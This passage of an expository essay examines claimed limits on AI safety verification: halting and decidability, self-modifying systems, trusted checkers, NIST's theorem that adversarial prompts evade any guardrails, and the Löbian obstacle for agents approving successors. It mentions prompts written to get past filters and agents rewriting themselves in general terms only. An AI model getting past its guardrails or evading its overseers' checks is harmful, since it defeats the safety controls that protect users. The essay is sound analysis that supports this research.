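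One approach is to start with components proven to have some property and combine them only through operations proven to preserve it. This produces infinitely many systems, each with a proof. For example, a designer can guarantee that a network's output is a valid probability by adding a final step that replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. The operations need their own proof because components that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Two pumps that can each fill a tank to at most 60%, for instance, can together make it overflow.

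Melo and colleagues propose using only systems that always halt. A feed-forward network with a fixed-size input always halts, and as with ACAS Xu, one can in principle test every possible input, here by running the judge on each output. They suggest limiting such a search to about 2⁸⁰ steps. Ten characters of ordinary text contain 80 bits, and a computer that tested a billion inputs per second would need about 38 million years to try every combination of those bits.

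Halting is also not enough by itself to make safety decidable. Let M again be the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, and consider this controller:

```
read a whole number n
run M for n steps
if M has halted: open the valve
otherwise: keep the valve shut
```

The controller halts on every input, and it keeps the valve shut for every n if and only if M never halts. If ZFC is consistent, the controller is safe, but ZFC cannot prove that it is safe. To make such questions decidable, one must also limit the input size, as Melo and colleagues do in their example of a feed-forward network.

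Their more practical suggestion is to have the judge check each output before release and replace any it rejects with a standard output that it accepts. This works for any network that halts, and nobody has to verify the network itself. But the guarantee covers only one output at a time. An agent that calls a language model in a loop could cause harm through a series of outputs that are each acceptable, and the loop might never end.

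To make agents halt, Melo and colleagues suggest either a step counter or a reward with a penalty that grows over time. The counter guarantees that the agent stops, but the penalty works only if the agent maximises the reward, which is part of what the designers wanted to verify. They acknowledge that a system that halts may still be misaligned or require too many resources to check, and that writing the judge would be the main difficulty in practice.

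### Systems that modify themselves

A proof about one program may not apply to the program that replaces it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a general AI that rewrites itself can therefore never have a lasting certificate of safety.

In reply to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for a single finite system, but objects that the guarantee must cover every finite configuration the system might turn into. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. However, many particular statements about all finite structures can be proved. For example, induction proves that every non-empty finite list has a last item.

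The main theorem concerns rules that turn each program into its next version. For certain rules, no algorithm can decide whether a program and its next version have the same safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be.

This conclusion does not follow, as an example from the paper shows. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer on every input, and the rule produces a next version that answers at most on input 0. The next version is always unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can always correctly predict that the next one will be unsafe. The two versions have the same status exactly when the current one is also unsafe, and no algorithm can decide whether it is.

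Under some rules for producing the next version of a system from the current one, it is undecidable whether the next version will ever give an answer, even when the current version is known to be safe. Suppose the next version begins by running another program that the current version names. It can give an answer only if that program halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. Designers therefore have good reason to avoid such rules.

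Gumbau Mezquita also claims that a certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing. A simple counterexample is a controller whose version n displays the number n, keeps the valve shut and installs version n + 1. Its behaviour changes every time, but induction proves that every version keeps the valve shut. (An AI that must itself prove its successor safe faces a further obstacle, which comes from Löb's theorem.)

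Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI supervise the first does not solve the problem, because the supervisor would need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. The proof assumes that every supervisor is as expressive as the system below it and also modifies itself. A proof checker needs neither property. The checker for ReLU certificates described earlier, for example, is far simpler than the verifiers that find the certificates. Gumbau Mezquita also objects that AI systems required to supply a proof before they act could not take safe actions whose proofs are too long. This makes such a system less useful, but it does not weaken the guarantee for the actions it does take.

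Another theorem in the paper is about verifiers that test a system on finitely many inputs. A system can pass such a verifier and still behave badly on every other input. This is a sound warning about testing, but Gumbau Mezquita extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that no verifier can inspect infinitely many inputs one by one. A verifier that reads the program doesn't have to, as the proof about the two-neuron network showed by covering infinitely many inputs with four cases.

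### A program that does the opposite of the verdict

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, state more carefully what people must assume about a checker. Their AI system, A, receives a task and either gives an answer or outputs "don't know". It may make random choices. They define three properties:

- A is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may output "don't know" as often as it likes.
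- A is trusted by a group of people if they all assume that it is accurate. They may base this on a proof, on tests or on both, and they may be wrong.
- A is a human-level reasoning system if it has some chance of solving every task for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that no system can have all three properties. "Accurate" here means the same as "sound" for a verifier.

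In the simplest case, the task is to determine whether a program is well-behaved, which means that it halts on every input. Assume that A always finishes and makes no random choices. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, which we can call G:

```
1   if A(G) = "well-behaved":
2       loop forever
3   otherwise:
4       return 0
```

Line 1 runs A on the text of G itself, which G can produce by a standard technique. This line always finishes because A does. If A outputs "well-behaved", G moves to line 2 and runs forever, which makes the verdict false, so an accurate A never gives it. On any other output, G skips to line 4 and halts, so G is well-behaved and the verdict "not well-behaved" would also be false. An accurate A must therefore output "don't know".

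Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G halts. A cannot solve this task, so A is not a human-level reasoning system.

The full proof also covers systems that make random choices or sometimes run forever. In this version, G takes two inputs, a program P and a record of A's run on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict "well-behaved", G runs P on the same two inputs and puts the word "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is accurate, G halts on every input, because it runs only programs that A has correctly approved. But A cannot approve G. If it did, someone could give G its own text and the record of that approval. G would then keep running itself on the same two inputs forever, so the approval would be false.

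In the version published at the conference FORC in 2026, Panigrahy and Sharan describe their proofs as interpretations of Gödel's and Turing's results. Their argument closely resembles the earlier proof of the second incompleteness theorem, in which F could prove only that if F is consistent, then the program P never halts. Here people can prove "if A is accurate, then G is well-behaved", and those who trust A can conclude that G is well-behaved. If A works by searching for proofs in ZFC and is accurate, then ZFC cannot prove that this G is well-behaved, because A would find the proof. A stronger theory that proves A accurate can also prove that G is well-behaved.

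### Time limits, harmful states and probabilities

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for questions that are clearly decidable. Let T be a number of steps, and let S be this program:

```
if A's verdict is "S does not halt within T steps": halt
otherwise: loop forever
```

If checker A quickly answered that program S does not halt within T steps, S would halt within T steps and the answer would be false. If A quickly answered that S does halt within T steps, S would loop forever, so that answer would be false too. An accurate A that finishes before roughly step T must therefore output "don't know". If A takes longer than T steps, it can correctly answer that S does not halt within T steps, because S is still running at step T.

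People who trust A can settle the question with a short proof, whose length does not depend on T. S halts only if A says that S does not halt within T steps, so if S did halt within T steps, A would be wrong. Since A is accurate, S does not halt within T steps. Anyone who doesn't trust A could still find the answer by running S for T steps, so this version is about how much computation is needed and involves no unprovable truth. Panigrahy and Sharan derive a similar result for deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph with T points, when a short program describes the graph.

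Another version concerns harmful states. Suppose that A always finishes and never enters a harmful state itself, and consider this program:

```
if A's verdict on this program is "harmless": open the valve
otherwise: keep the valve shut
```

An accurate A cannot give the verdict "harmless", so the program keeps the valve shut and is harmless. Panigrahy and Sharan extend this to every property covered by Rice's theorem. However, A's failure to approve this program matters very little for safety. The program is harmless only because A does not approve it, and as with the earlier valve controller, an engineer could replace it with one that always keeps the valve shut.

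Their last version replaces accuracy with a form of calibration. If A outputs "halts" for a program with probability p greater than 0, the program's actual probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p. The same rule applies to the output "does not halt". Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program that runs A on the program's own text many times to test whether p is above or below ½. The program loops forever if p seems to be above ½ and halts if p seems to be below ½. The test is right with probability at least 0.99, unless p is exactly ½, in which case it usually never finishes.

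| Probability p that A outputs "halts" | Probability that the program halts | Is A calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| above ½ | at most 0.01 | no |
| exactly ½ | at most 0.1 | no |
| above 0 but below ½ | at least 0.99 | no |
| 0 | at least 0.99 | possibly |

So a calibrated A never outputs "halts", although the program halts with probability at least 0.99. Panigrahy and Sharan state that A must output "don't know" every time, but their proof does not show this, because their definition still lets A output "does not halt" with probability up to about a quarter. The main point still holds, since A never gives the right answer.

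Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of calibration is also much stricter than the usual one. A weather forecaster is usually called calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Because this is an average over many days, one bad forecast hardly changes it. They require A to be approximately right about every single program, including one designed to defeat it. A system could fail on that program and still be calibrated in the usual sense.

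### Whether people have an advantage

In the simplest case, people can run G and see that it halts, without needing to trust A. A second checker can do the same if it runs each program for a while and approves those that take no input and halt. So G defeats A, but not every checker. Panigrahy and Sharan argue that if A is upgraded to handle G, the new system will have its own version of G. This is correct, and it means that for every accurate checker there is some program it cannot judge, but not that there is a program that people can judge and no checker can.

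In the full version, nobody can run G on every input, so people do have to rely on A's accuracy to conclude that G always halts. If A has mistakenly approved a program that never halts, G will run that program on some input and will not halt either, so their conclusion will be false.

Giving A the information that it is accurate would not help, because G's behavior depends on whatever verdict A gives. People can face the same problem. Suppose Ben asks Ann, "Will you answer no to this question?" Ann will be wrong whether she answers yes or no. She can avoid a mistake only by declining to answer, and then Ben can truthfully say that she did not answer no. He can do this because the question is about Ann's answer, not because he reasons better than she does.

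If a person's way of judging programs could be written as a program, we could build a version of G that runs it and does the opposite. An accurate person would have to answer "don't know", while a colleague who trusted that person could work out the solution. The person would then not meet Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of a human-level reasoner. They write that they don't aim to show that human reasoning is strictly superior, and their theorem gives no reason to think that it is.

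### The Lucas-Penrose argument

Lucas and Penrose tried to show that people have an advantage over every machine because people can see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true. The second incompleteness theorem strengthens the objection that people would first need to know that the machine's theory is consistent.

Suppose a machine can prove exactly the mathematical statements that a certain person can, and let F be the theory consisting of those statements. If the person could prove F consistent, F would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. People may well believe that their mathematical reasoning is consistent, but then engineers could give a machine the same assumption. Panigrahy and Sharan describe people's inability to be certain that their own reasoning is sound as a core objection, and trace criticism of such arguments back to Turing in 1950.

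Their own theorem avoids this problem by making accuracy and trust explicit conditions. It does not apply to an AI system that people have no reason to trust, and it does not assume that people can recognise which systems are accurate. This makes the theorem correct, but it shows only that people who start with an extra premise about A can prove something that A cannot output.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

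*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that a trustworthy AI must sometimes answer "I don't know". The argument starts from the fact that the same question can be worded in many ways. In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments that deliver a₁ and a₂ per second, and the AI must choose how long to use each to minimize the total time. The patient should receive only the faster treatment, or any combination if the two are equally fast.

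The difficulty arises because the question may specify each rate by a program that computes it to any desired accuracy. Many programs compute the same number, so each problem has many equivalent descriptions. If the AI has to handle only one description of each problem, it can always be right. It can store in advance the answer to the only problem in the collection with equal rates. For any other problem, it can compute both rates more and more accurately until they differ.

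But an AI that must answer every description will make infinitely many mistakes. A program much like G produces one. Let a₁ be ½, and let the program for a₂ run the AI on this very question. Until the AI answers, the program gives ½ as its approximation of a₂. If the AI chooses the first treatment, the program makes a₂ slightly larger than ½, and if the AI chooses the second, slightly smaller. Either way, the AI has chosen the slower treatment. Bastounis and colleagues show that for an AI written in MATLAB, one can write down a trillion descriptions on which it fails, each at most 3,312 symbols longer than the AI's own code.

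They also prove that no algorithm can reliably detect these mistakes, and that even a randomised checker can't be right with a probability above ½ on every input. Hansen (2026), a co-author, explains that an AI that is "pretty sure" could rewrite itself to become completely certain. For yes-or-no verdicts, if a checker is right more than half the time on every input, another program can go through all its possible random choices and adopt the verdict that more than half of them produce, which is always correct. "Pretty sure" here means a guarantee that covers every input, which is much stronger than being fairly confident about one answer.

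An AI can avoid all these mistakes if it is allowed to abstain. It runs for a set time, then either gives a correct answer with a proof or says "I don't know". With enough time, it solves every problem in which one treatment is faster and abstains only when the rates are equal. In verification terms, it is sound but incomplete.

Hansen claims that no modern chatbot has such a mechanism and that superintelligence is impossible without one. The theorem gives little support for these strong claims about practice. If a question states the rates as 1/10 and 1/2, a computer can compare them exactly, so the paradox does not arise. Even in the constructed failures, the two treatments are almost equally fast, so choosing the wrong one barely delays the patient. The theorem therefore does not explain why chatbots make mistakes on ordinary arithmetic questions.

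## The NIST proof about AI guardrails

Another argument from incompleteness to AI relies on program length rather than the halting problem. On 9 June 2026 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced a proof by its senior scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the filters, rules and training that companies use to keep an AI system from producing harmful output. An adversarial prompt is an input written to get past them.

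*IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. The preprint, Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), describes the result as an extension of Gödel's theorem that covers every present and future AI system, including superintelligence, because it assumes only that such systems compute. The journal abstract no longer mentions Gödel, but NIST's announcement does. The announcement treats guardrails as a system with finitely many rules, like the ones Gödel studied, and concludes that some prompt will always make an AI system disregard them. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) repeated this conclusion.

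The conclusion may well be true of today's chatbots, but the preprint's proof does not establish it. The truths that the proof shows to be unprovable concern program length, not what gets past a filter.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. A text that repeats "ab" half a million times has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. For a million letters chosen at random, the shortest program is usually about as long as one that contains the whole text in compressed form. K(x) depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x, since one can put an interpreter for the old language in front of the program.

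Fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one text. So only finitely many texts have complexity n or less, and every infinite collection of texts contains some with higher complexity. Most texts are complex, since fewer than one in a thousand texts of a given length in bits have a program more than ten bits shorter than the text.

If one knows a program of at most n bits that prints x and halts, one can prove that K(x) is at most n by running it. Proving that K(x) is greater than n means ruling out every program of up to n bits, including programs that run for a very long time and might still print x. "K(x) > n" is a "never" statement because it means that none of these programs ever prints x and halts.

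### Chaitin's theorem

In a 1974 paper, Gregory Chaitin used Kolmogorov complexity to give a version of the incompleteness theorem. For every sound theory T, there is a threshold such that, when n is above it, T proves no statement of the form "K(x) > n" for any text x, where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x.

To see why, take n to be a million and consider this program:

```
for each proof in T, in order of length:
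    if it ends in "K(x) > 1,000,000" for some text x:
        print x and halt
```

The program has to include the axioms and rules of T, the search loop and the number 1,000,000. Suppose this takes 10,000 bits, which is plausible for ZFC because the table of the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC fits into about 4,300 bits. If T proved that some text has complexity above a million, the program would find such a proof and print the text. A 10,000-bit program would then have printed a text that T had proved no program of up to a million bits can print. T would have proved something false, which a sound theory never does. So T has no such proof, and the program runs forever.

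The same argument works for every larger n, because doubling n adds only about one bit to the program. It also works if T is merely consistent, as long as T can check finite runs, since T could then refute any false "never" statement. The argument resembles Berry's paradox about "the smallest number that no phrase under twelve words defines", which itself has only ten words.

Nearly all two-million-bit texts have complexity above a million, so T leaves a huge number of such truths unproved. But anyone who picks a two-million-bit text at random can be almost certain that its complexity is above a million.

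### From program length to forbidden prompts

Vassilev applies this theorem to an organisation's content policy, Π. The set Γ consists of the prompts that Π "deems unacceptable and blocks". Vassilev first argues that Γ is infinite. If Γ had a longest prompt, adding a harmless sentence to it would produce a longer prompt that also belongs to Γ. Vassilev then introduces a checker, which takes a statement and a proposed proof, and returns 1 if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. Theorem 2 in the preprint is that, for every checker, some truth about the policy has no proof that the checker accepts. Vassilev concludes that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy".

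When introducing the checker, Vassilev gives the example "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable". An unprovable truth of this kind would at least be relevant to guardrails, but the proof of Theorem 2 is about another statement, "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", which means K(x) > n. The rest is Chaitin's argument, with x limited to prompts in Γ.

A simple example shows that the conclusion does not follow. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "explosive", and a filter searches each prompt for that word. Let x be the word "explosive" followed by two million random bits. Its complexity is almost certainly above a million, but ZFC cannot prove this. The filter still blocks x after reading the first word. Theorem 2 is true for this policy, yet the filter blocks every forbidden prompt.

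The theorem would also hold if Γ were the set of harmless prompts, or the set of texts "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on. Every infinite set of texts has highly complex members that a given theory cannot prove to be highly complex, whether or not a filter blocks them.

The definition of Γ causes another problem. If Γ contains only prompts that the policy blocks, then the prompts in Theorem 2 are all blocked. If Γ instead contains every prompt that the organisation wants to block, including those its filters miss, the definition fits Vassilev's conclusion better. But the proof would then have to show that the filters miss something, and it does not cover what a filter does with a prompt.

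The search program in Vassilev's proof loops over "every prompt x ∈ Γ" up to a given length, whereas the one above goes through every text. A program can loop over Γ only if it has a method for recognising the prompts in Γ, and Vassilev counts that method as part of the program's fixed length. But the organisation could use the same method as a filter that blocks exactly the prompts in Γ. So if Γ is the set of prompts the organisation wants to block, the proof as written applies only to policies that have a perfect filter.

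This flaw is easy to repair, because the program can search through proofs about all texts, as Chaitin's does. Theorem 2 is then correct for every infinite Γ, but its proof now uses only the fact that Γ is infinite.

### The missing premise

A single rule that refuses every prompt is a finite set of guardrails, and no prompt can evade it. NIST's conclusion therefore requires at least the additional assumption that the system must answer some prompts.

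Even this isn't enough. A railway could offer a chatbot that answers from a timetable and accepts only the question "When is the next train from A to B?", where A and B come from a fixed list of stations. The chatbot is useful, and its filter can check each prompt against a finite list of permitted questions.

The conclusion does follow from two stronger premises. The first is that no algorithm can separate forbidden prompts from harmless ones. The second is that the filter always reaches a decision and never refuses a harmless prompt. If such a filter blocked every forbidden prompt, it would separate the two kinds, which the first premise rules out. So at least one forbidden prompt must get through.

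Some policies do satisfy the first premise. If users may submit any program, and the policy forbids programs that would ever send an email, then no algorithm can classify every program correctly. But this is the undecidability argument from the previous section, and Kolmogorov complexity adds nothing to it. Designers can respond in the same way, by refusing some harmless prompts. Vassilev doesn't argue for either premise, and the search program in the preprint contradicts the first.

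NIST's announcement contains a better argument for the conclusion. In it, Vassilev points out that human language offers many ways to hide a harmful request. Nobody has an exact definition of a harmful request that a filter could apply, so any filter people write is likely to miss some. This is a good reason to expect failures in a general chatbot, but it concerns the gap between a formal rule and what people mean by harm, and it doesn't depend on Gödel's theorems.

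### Prompts of limited length

Real AI systems accept only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. Vassilev proves a second version of the theorem for such systems. In one case of the proof, programs of up to n bits can print all the forbidden prompts, so "K(x) > n" is false for each of them. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because no checker can verify the statement, but the statement is false, and the theorem requires one that is true and unprovable.

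One can avoid this case by choosing n above Chaitin's threshold but small enough that the forbidden prompts outnumber the programs of up to n bits. A context window of a million tokens holds about four million characters, so many values of n normally qualify. The repaired theorem is still only about program length.

A limited window also makes NIST's general conclusion harder to defend. If a policy is exact, the forbidden prompts that fit in the window form a finite list, and a filter that used this list would make no mistakes, though nobody could write the list down. Vassilev reasonably assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than possible adversarial prompts, but one rule can cover any number of prompts, as the filter for "explosive" does.

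Vassilev is right that no organisation has the resources to test every prompt that fits in a modern context window. This is a serious obstacle to certifying a chatbot by testing alone, but it comes from the number of prompts, not from incompleteness.

The preprint also includes the more general claim that there are truths no AI system can verify. This claim is much closer to what Chaitin proved. It holds for any system that accepts only what one fixed, sound theory can prove. Vassilev adds that AI systems may still prove things people do not yet know, and that people face similar limits.

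### Compliant behaviour that is hard to describe

Munawar Hasan of Michigan Technological University published a related argument in April 2026, naming Vassilev's work as a key inspiration. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) considers proofs that a system's behaviour is acceptable, rather than filters for prompts. A text x records one input, the system's output and the policy. For a self-driving car, these might be the sensor readings, a decision to brake and a minimum stopping distance. P(x) is the statement that the output complies with the policy on that input.

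Hasan proves that if n is large enough, a sound theory cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". The proof is again Chaitin's. If the theory proved such statements for arbitrarily large n, a short program could search for one and print its x, so x would not be complex. Hasan also assumes that compliant texts are common, to show that some have high complexity, but it would be enough to assume there are infinitely many.

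This theorem is correct. Hasan draws the corollary that no fixed, sound verifier can certify all compliant instances above any given level of complexity, and presents this as a fundamental limit of AI safety verification that more computing power cannot remove.

The corollary does not follow, because a theory that cannot prove "A and B" may still prove A. For example, if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove "2 + 2 = 4 and ZFC is consistent", but it can still prove that 2 + 2 = 4. In Hasan's theorem, the unprovable part is K(x) > n, which a safety engineer does not need to prove.

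The lecture notes *Incompressibility and Incompleteness* observe that a simple theory can determine whether a very complex number is odd or even. A number with a million random digits is odd if its last digit is 7. The proof has to refer to the number, but it doesn't need a shorter description of the other digits.

The same is true of any policy for which compliance is computable, meaning that an algorithm can decide whether each instance complies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every consistent theory that contains Q can represent such a property by a formula, which the theory proves for each number that has the property and refutes for each number that does not. If x complies, the algorithm's run on x is a finite calculation that even a theory as weak as Q can verify step by step. So Q proves "x complies" for every compliant x, no matter how complex x is.

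Hasan's main examples are collision avoidance and minimum stopping distance. If x records finitely many measurements, and the policy specifies exactly what to calculate from them, compliance is computable. A long record from a busy road may have very high complexity because the measurements are very noisy. Checking it might mean comparing a million recorded distances with a limit, which takes longer than checking ten but involves no unprovable statement. Predicting what the other cars will do next is much harder, but that prediction is not part of the record.

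For some other policies, the corollary's conclusion is true. Suppose the output y is a program, and the policy requires that running it never opens a valve. Because halting is undecidable, a sound theory must leave infinitely many compliant programs without a proof of compliance, and some of these are complex. But simple programs can also lack a proof. The valve controller built from the 215-state machine has a description of a few thousand bits, and ZFC cannot prove it safe if ZFC is consistent. The million-digit number has a description hundreds of times longer, but it is very easy to prove odd.

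Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output, so that a checker only has to verify the proof. This is often a good idea, for the same reasons as other certificates, but the corollary doesn't support it. If a fixed theory really had no proof that a certain complex instance complies, the system could not attach one for a checker that accepts only that theory's proofs.

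In 2025, the philosopher Luciano Floridi also used Kolmogorov complexity to propose a limit on AI. He defined a system's certainty as its probability of being correct on its worst input, and its scope as the complexity of its set of inputs plus that of its set of outputs. He conjectured that for sufficiently expressive systems, certainty multiplied by scope never exceeds a fixed constant below 1. Immediato (2025) disproved this in *No Universal Hyperbola* with a system that stores the right answer for each of finitely many inputs. Its certainty is 1 however complex the answers are, so the product can be arbitrarily large. As with Hasan's corollary, complex data need not make a system's answers less reliable.

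No one appears to have published criticism of Vassilev's or Hasan's proof as of early December 2026, so these objections have no published reply.

### The advice to keep testing and updating

NIST uses Vassilev's theorem to argue against a "one and done" approach to AI security. It recommends that organisations employ red teams, which look for adversarial prompts before attackers find them, and update their guardrails whenever a new one appears. It also advises them to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev aims to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

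This is sensible advice for a general chatbot, and it doesn't depend on the theorem. Vassilev also cites a large public competition, described by Andy Zou and colleagues in 2025, in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time. These failures are direct evidence that current guardrails are weak, and they give a company a much better reason to keep testing than a theorem about the length of programs does.

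The theorem also can't show whether an update helps, because the old and new sets of guardrails are both finite and it applies equally to both. Vassilev acknowledges that the theorem gives no explicit guidance on how to update a policy, and suggests adding rules for newly discovered prompts. Attacks that worked against the old policy may then fail, but only tests can show whether they do.

In NIST's announcement, Vassilev compares updating guardrails to adding axioms to a theory that remains incomplete. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because no theorem like Gödel's shows that adding rules to a filter always leaves a gap. An update to a general chatbot will probably leave many gaps, but the railway could close every gap in its filter by limiting its chatbot to the list of permitted questions.

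## An AI that must prove its successor safe

People decide when to update a chatbot's guardrails, but an AI agent that rewrites its own code may have to judge the new version itself. A cautious designer might require the agent to prove a successor safe before installing it. This rule works for some successors but causes problems if the successor will also act on its own proofs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors that share its goals and its way of making decisions, so the same pattern repeats from one version to the next. The obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

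### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory with enough arithmetic, such as PA. Write □P for the arithmetical statement that T proves P, and P → Q for "if P, then Q". Löb's theorem needs only three facts about T, which logicians call the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb provability conditions:

1. If T proves P, then T proves □P.
2. T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
3. T proves that if □P, then □□P.

Condition 1 holds because a proof is a finite text that T can check. Condition 2 holds because a proof of P → Q and a proof of P together give a proof of Q. Condition 3 holds because the reasoning behind condition 1 can be carried out in T.

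The statement □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only if T proves P. For example, if PA does not prove Goldbach's conjecture, it also does not prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true".

To see why, suppose T proves □P → P. The method that produced Gödel's sentence G also gives a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → P. In words, S means "if T proves this sentence, then P". The proof then has five steps:

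1. S implies □S → P, so by conditions 1 and 2, T proves □S → □(□S → P). Using condition 2 again, T proves □S → (□□S → □P).
2. By condition 3, T proves □S → □□S. Together with step 1, this gives □S → □P.
3. T proves □P → P by assumption, so it proves □S → P.
4. This is equivalent to S, so T proves S. By condition 1, T also proves □S.
5. From □S and □S → P, T proves P.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which P is 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, the statement □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T). If T proved Con(T), T would prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

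### A successor that acts on its own proofs

Suppose agent A takes an action only after proving in the theory T that the action is safe. A is considering whether to install B, a faster agent that follows the same rule. B would control a valve that must stay shut, and T proves that opening the valve is unsafe.

B will open the valve only if it finds a proof in T that opening it is safe. To approve B, A must therefore prove that T contains no such proof. If there were one, T would prove that opening the valve is both safe and unsafe, so T would be inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent T would prove everything, including that opening the valve is safe. A therefore has to prove Con(T), which it cannot do in T if T is consistent.

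The same problem arises for actions whose safety is still unknown. A can reason that B will have a safety proof for any action it takes. To conclude that the action is safe, A needs the statement "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. A would have to find those proofs itself, so there would be little point in building a faster successor.

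A theory whose axioms include □P → P for every P, where □ means "provable in that same theory", would not solve the problem. By Löb's theorem, it proves every P, including the statement that opening the valve is safe, so an agent that used it could justify any action.

### A chain of successors

A can trust proofs in a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be PA together with every statement of the form "if T₀ proves P, then P". Let T₂ be T₁ together with every statement of the form "if T₁ proves P, then P", and let T₃ extend T₂ in the same way. Anyone who believes that PA proves only truths should accept all of these theories, because each new axiom is true if the previous theory proves only truths.

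An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, but each replacement lowers the level:

| Version | Theory | Same-rule successors in this tower that it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| first | T₃ | those that use T₂, T₁ or T₀ |
| second | T₂ | those that use T₁ or T₀ |
| third | T₁ | those that use T₀ |
| fourth | T₀ | none |

Later versions can also prove less, so the supposed improvements make the agents worse at recognising safe actions. For example, a controller might open the valve only if a search finds a contradiction in PA. The first three versions can prove this controller safe, because their theories prove PA consistent, but the fourth cannot.

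Designers can allow more replacements by starting at a higher level. A tower of a million levels allows a million replacements, which may be more than anyone needs. Combining all the finite levels into one theory still leaves the chain finite. An agent that uses the combined theory can choose any finite level for its successor, but only finitely many levels remain after that. No version can approve a successor with the same or a stronger theory by this method.

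### Proofs about the next κ steps

Another proposal, parametric polymorphism, lets every version use the same theory. In one form of it, the theory contains a name κ for an unspecified whole number. Call this theory T(κ). It consists of PA and, for every property φ, the axiom

if κ > 0 and T(κ) proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The agent may take an action only if T(κ) proves that the action leads to no harm in the next κ steps. Suppose the agent wants to install a successor with the same theory and rule, and installation takes one step. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is positive, the successor acts only on proofs that its next κ steps are harmless, so by the axiom its next κ − 1 steps really are harmless. The agent checks directly that the installation step is harmless, which makes κ harmless steps. It can therefore approve the successor, which can approve the next one in the same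 way.

This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because T(κ) cannot prove that κ is positive. If it could, it would prove "if T(κ) proves P, then P" for every P that does not mention κ, and would be inconsistent.

People who trust PA can conclude more than the agents can. The new axioms are true for κ = 0, because they apply only to positive κ. Everything T(κ) proves is therefore true for κ = 0, which makes the axioms true for κ = 1, and so on for every whole number. So no version causes harm, however many replacements there are.

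The method depends on the goal being a "never" statement, because any violation of such a goal happens after finitely many steps. It does not work as directly for a goal such as "eventually repair the pump". If the agent and all its successors keep putting off the repair, the goal is never met, but there is no particular step at which they have failed.

Some other agents can tile if they know enough about their surroundings. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed this for proof-based agents in environments with certain provable properties. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) extended the result to environments described by causal graphs (diagrams of what influences what) that have a particular structure.

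### Limits on the length of proofs

Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, but a real successor will stop searching at some point. For a fixed limit, the safety question is decidable. If B reads only proofs of up to 1,000 symbols, A could in principle check every text up to that length and confirm that none proves that opening the valve is safe. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ such texts. A shorter argument may exist for any particular limit, but the goal is a single argument that covers successors with larger and larger limits.

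Critch (2016) showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that a form of Löb's theorem still applies when proof length is limited. Let p(k) be a statement about each number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows fast enough with k. If T proves that, for all large k, p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then T proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k. An agent that trusted its successors' proofs in this way for every possible p could therefore prove false statements too, so limiting resources does not remove the obstacle.

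Critch uses the theorem to help agents cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other will cooperate. If their search limits are large enough, both cooperate, even though each program's choice depends on the other's. To see why, let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P has a short proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so P is true. The bounded theorem turns this conditional statement into a short proof of P, which both programs then find. Earlier schemes made a program cooperate only with an exact copy of itself, so a trivial difference in the code could prevent cooperation.

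*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead proposes logics of belief in which Löb's theorem does not hold. The proof above used only the three provability conditions and the self-referential sentence S, so any such logic must lack at least one of these. It therefore cannot describe everything an agent proves in PA or a stronger theory.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

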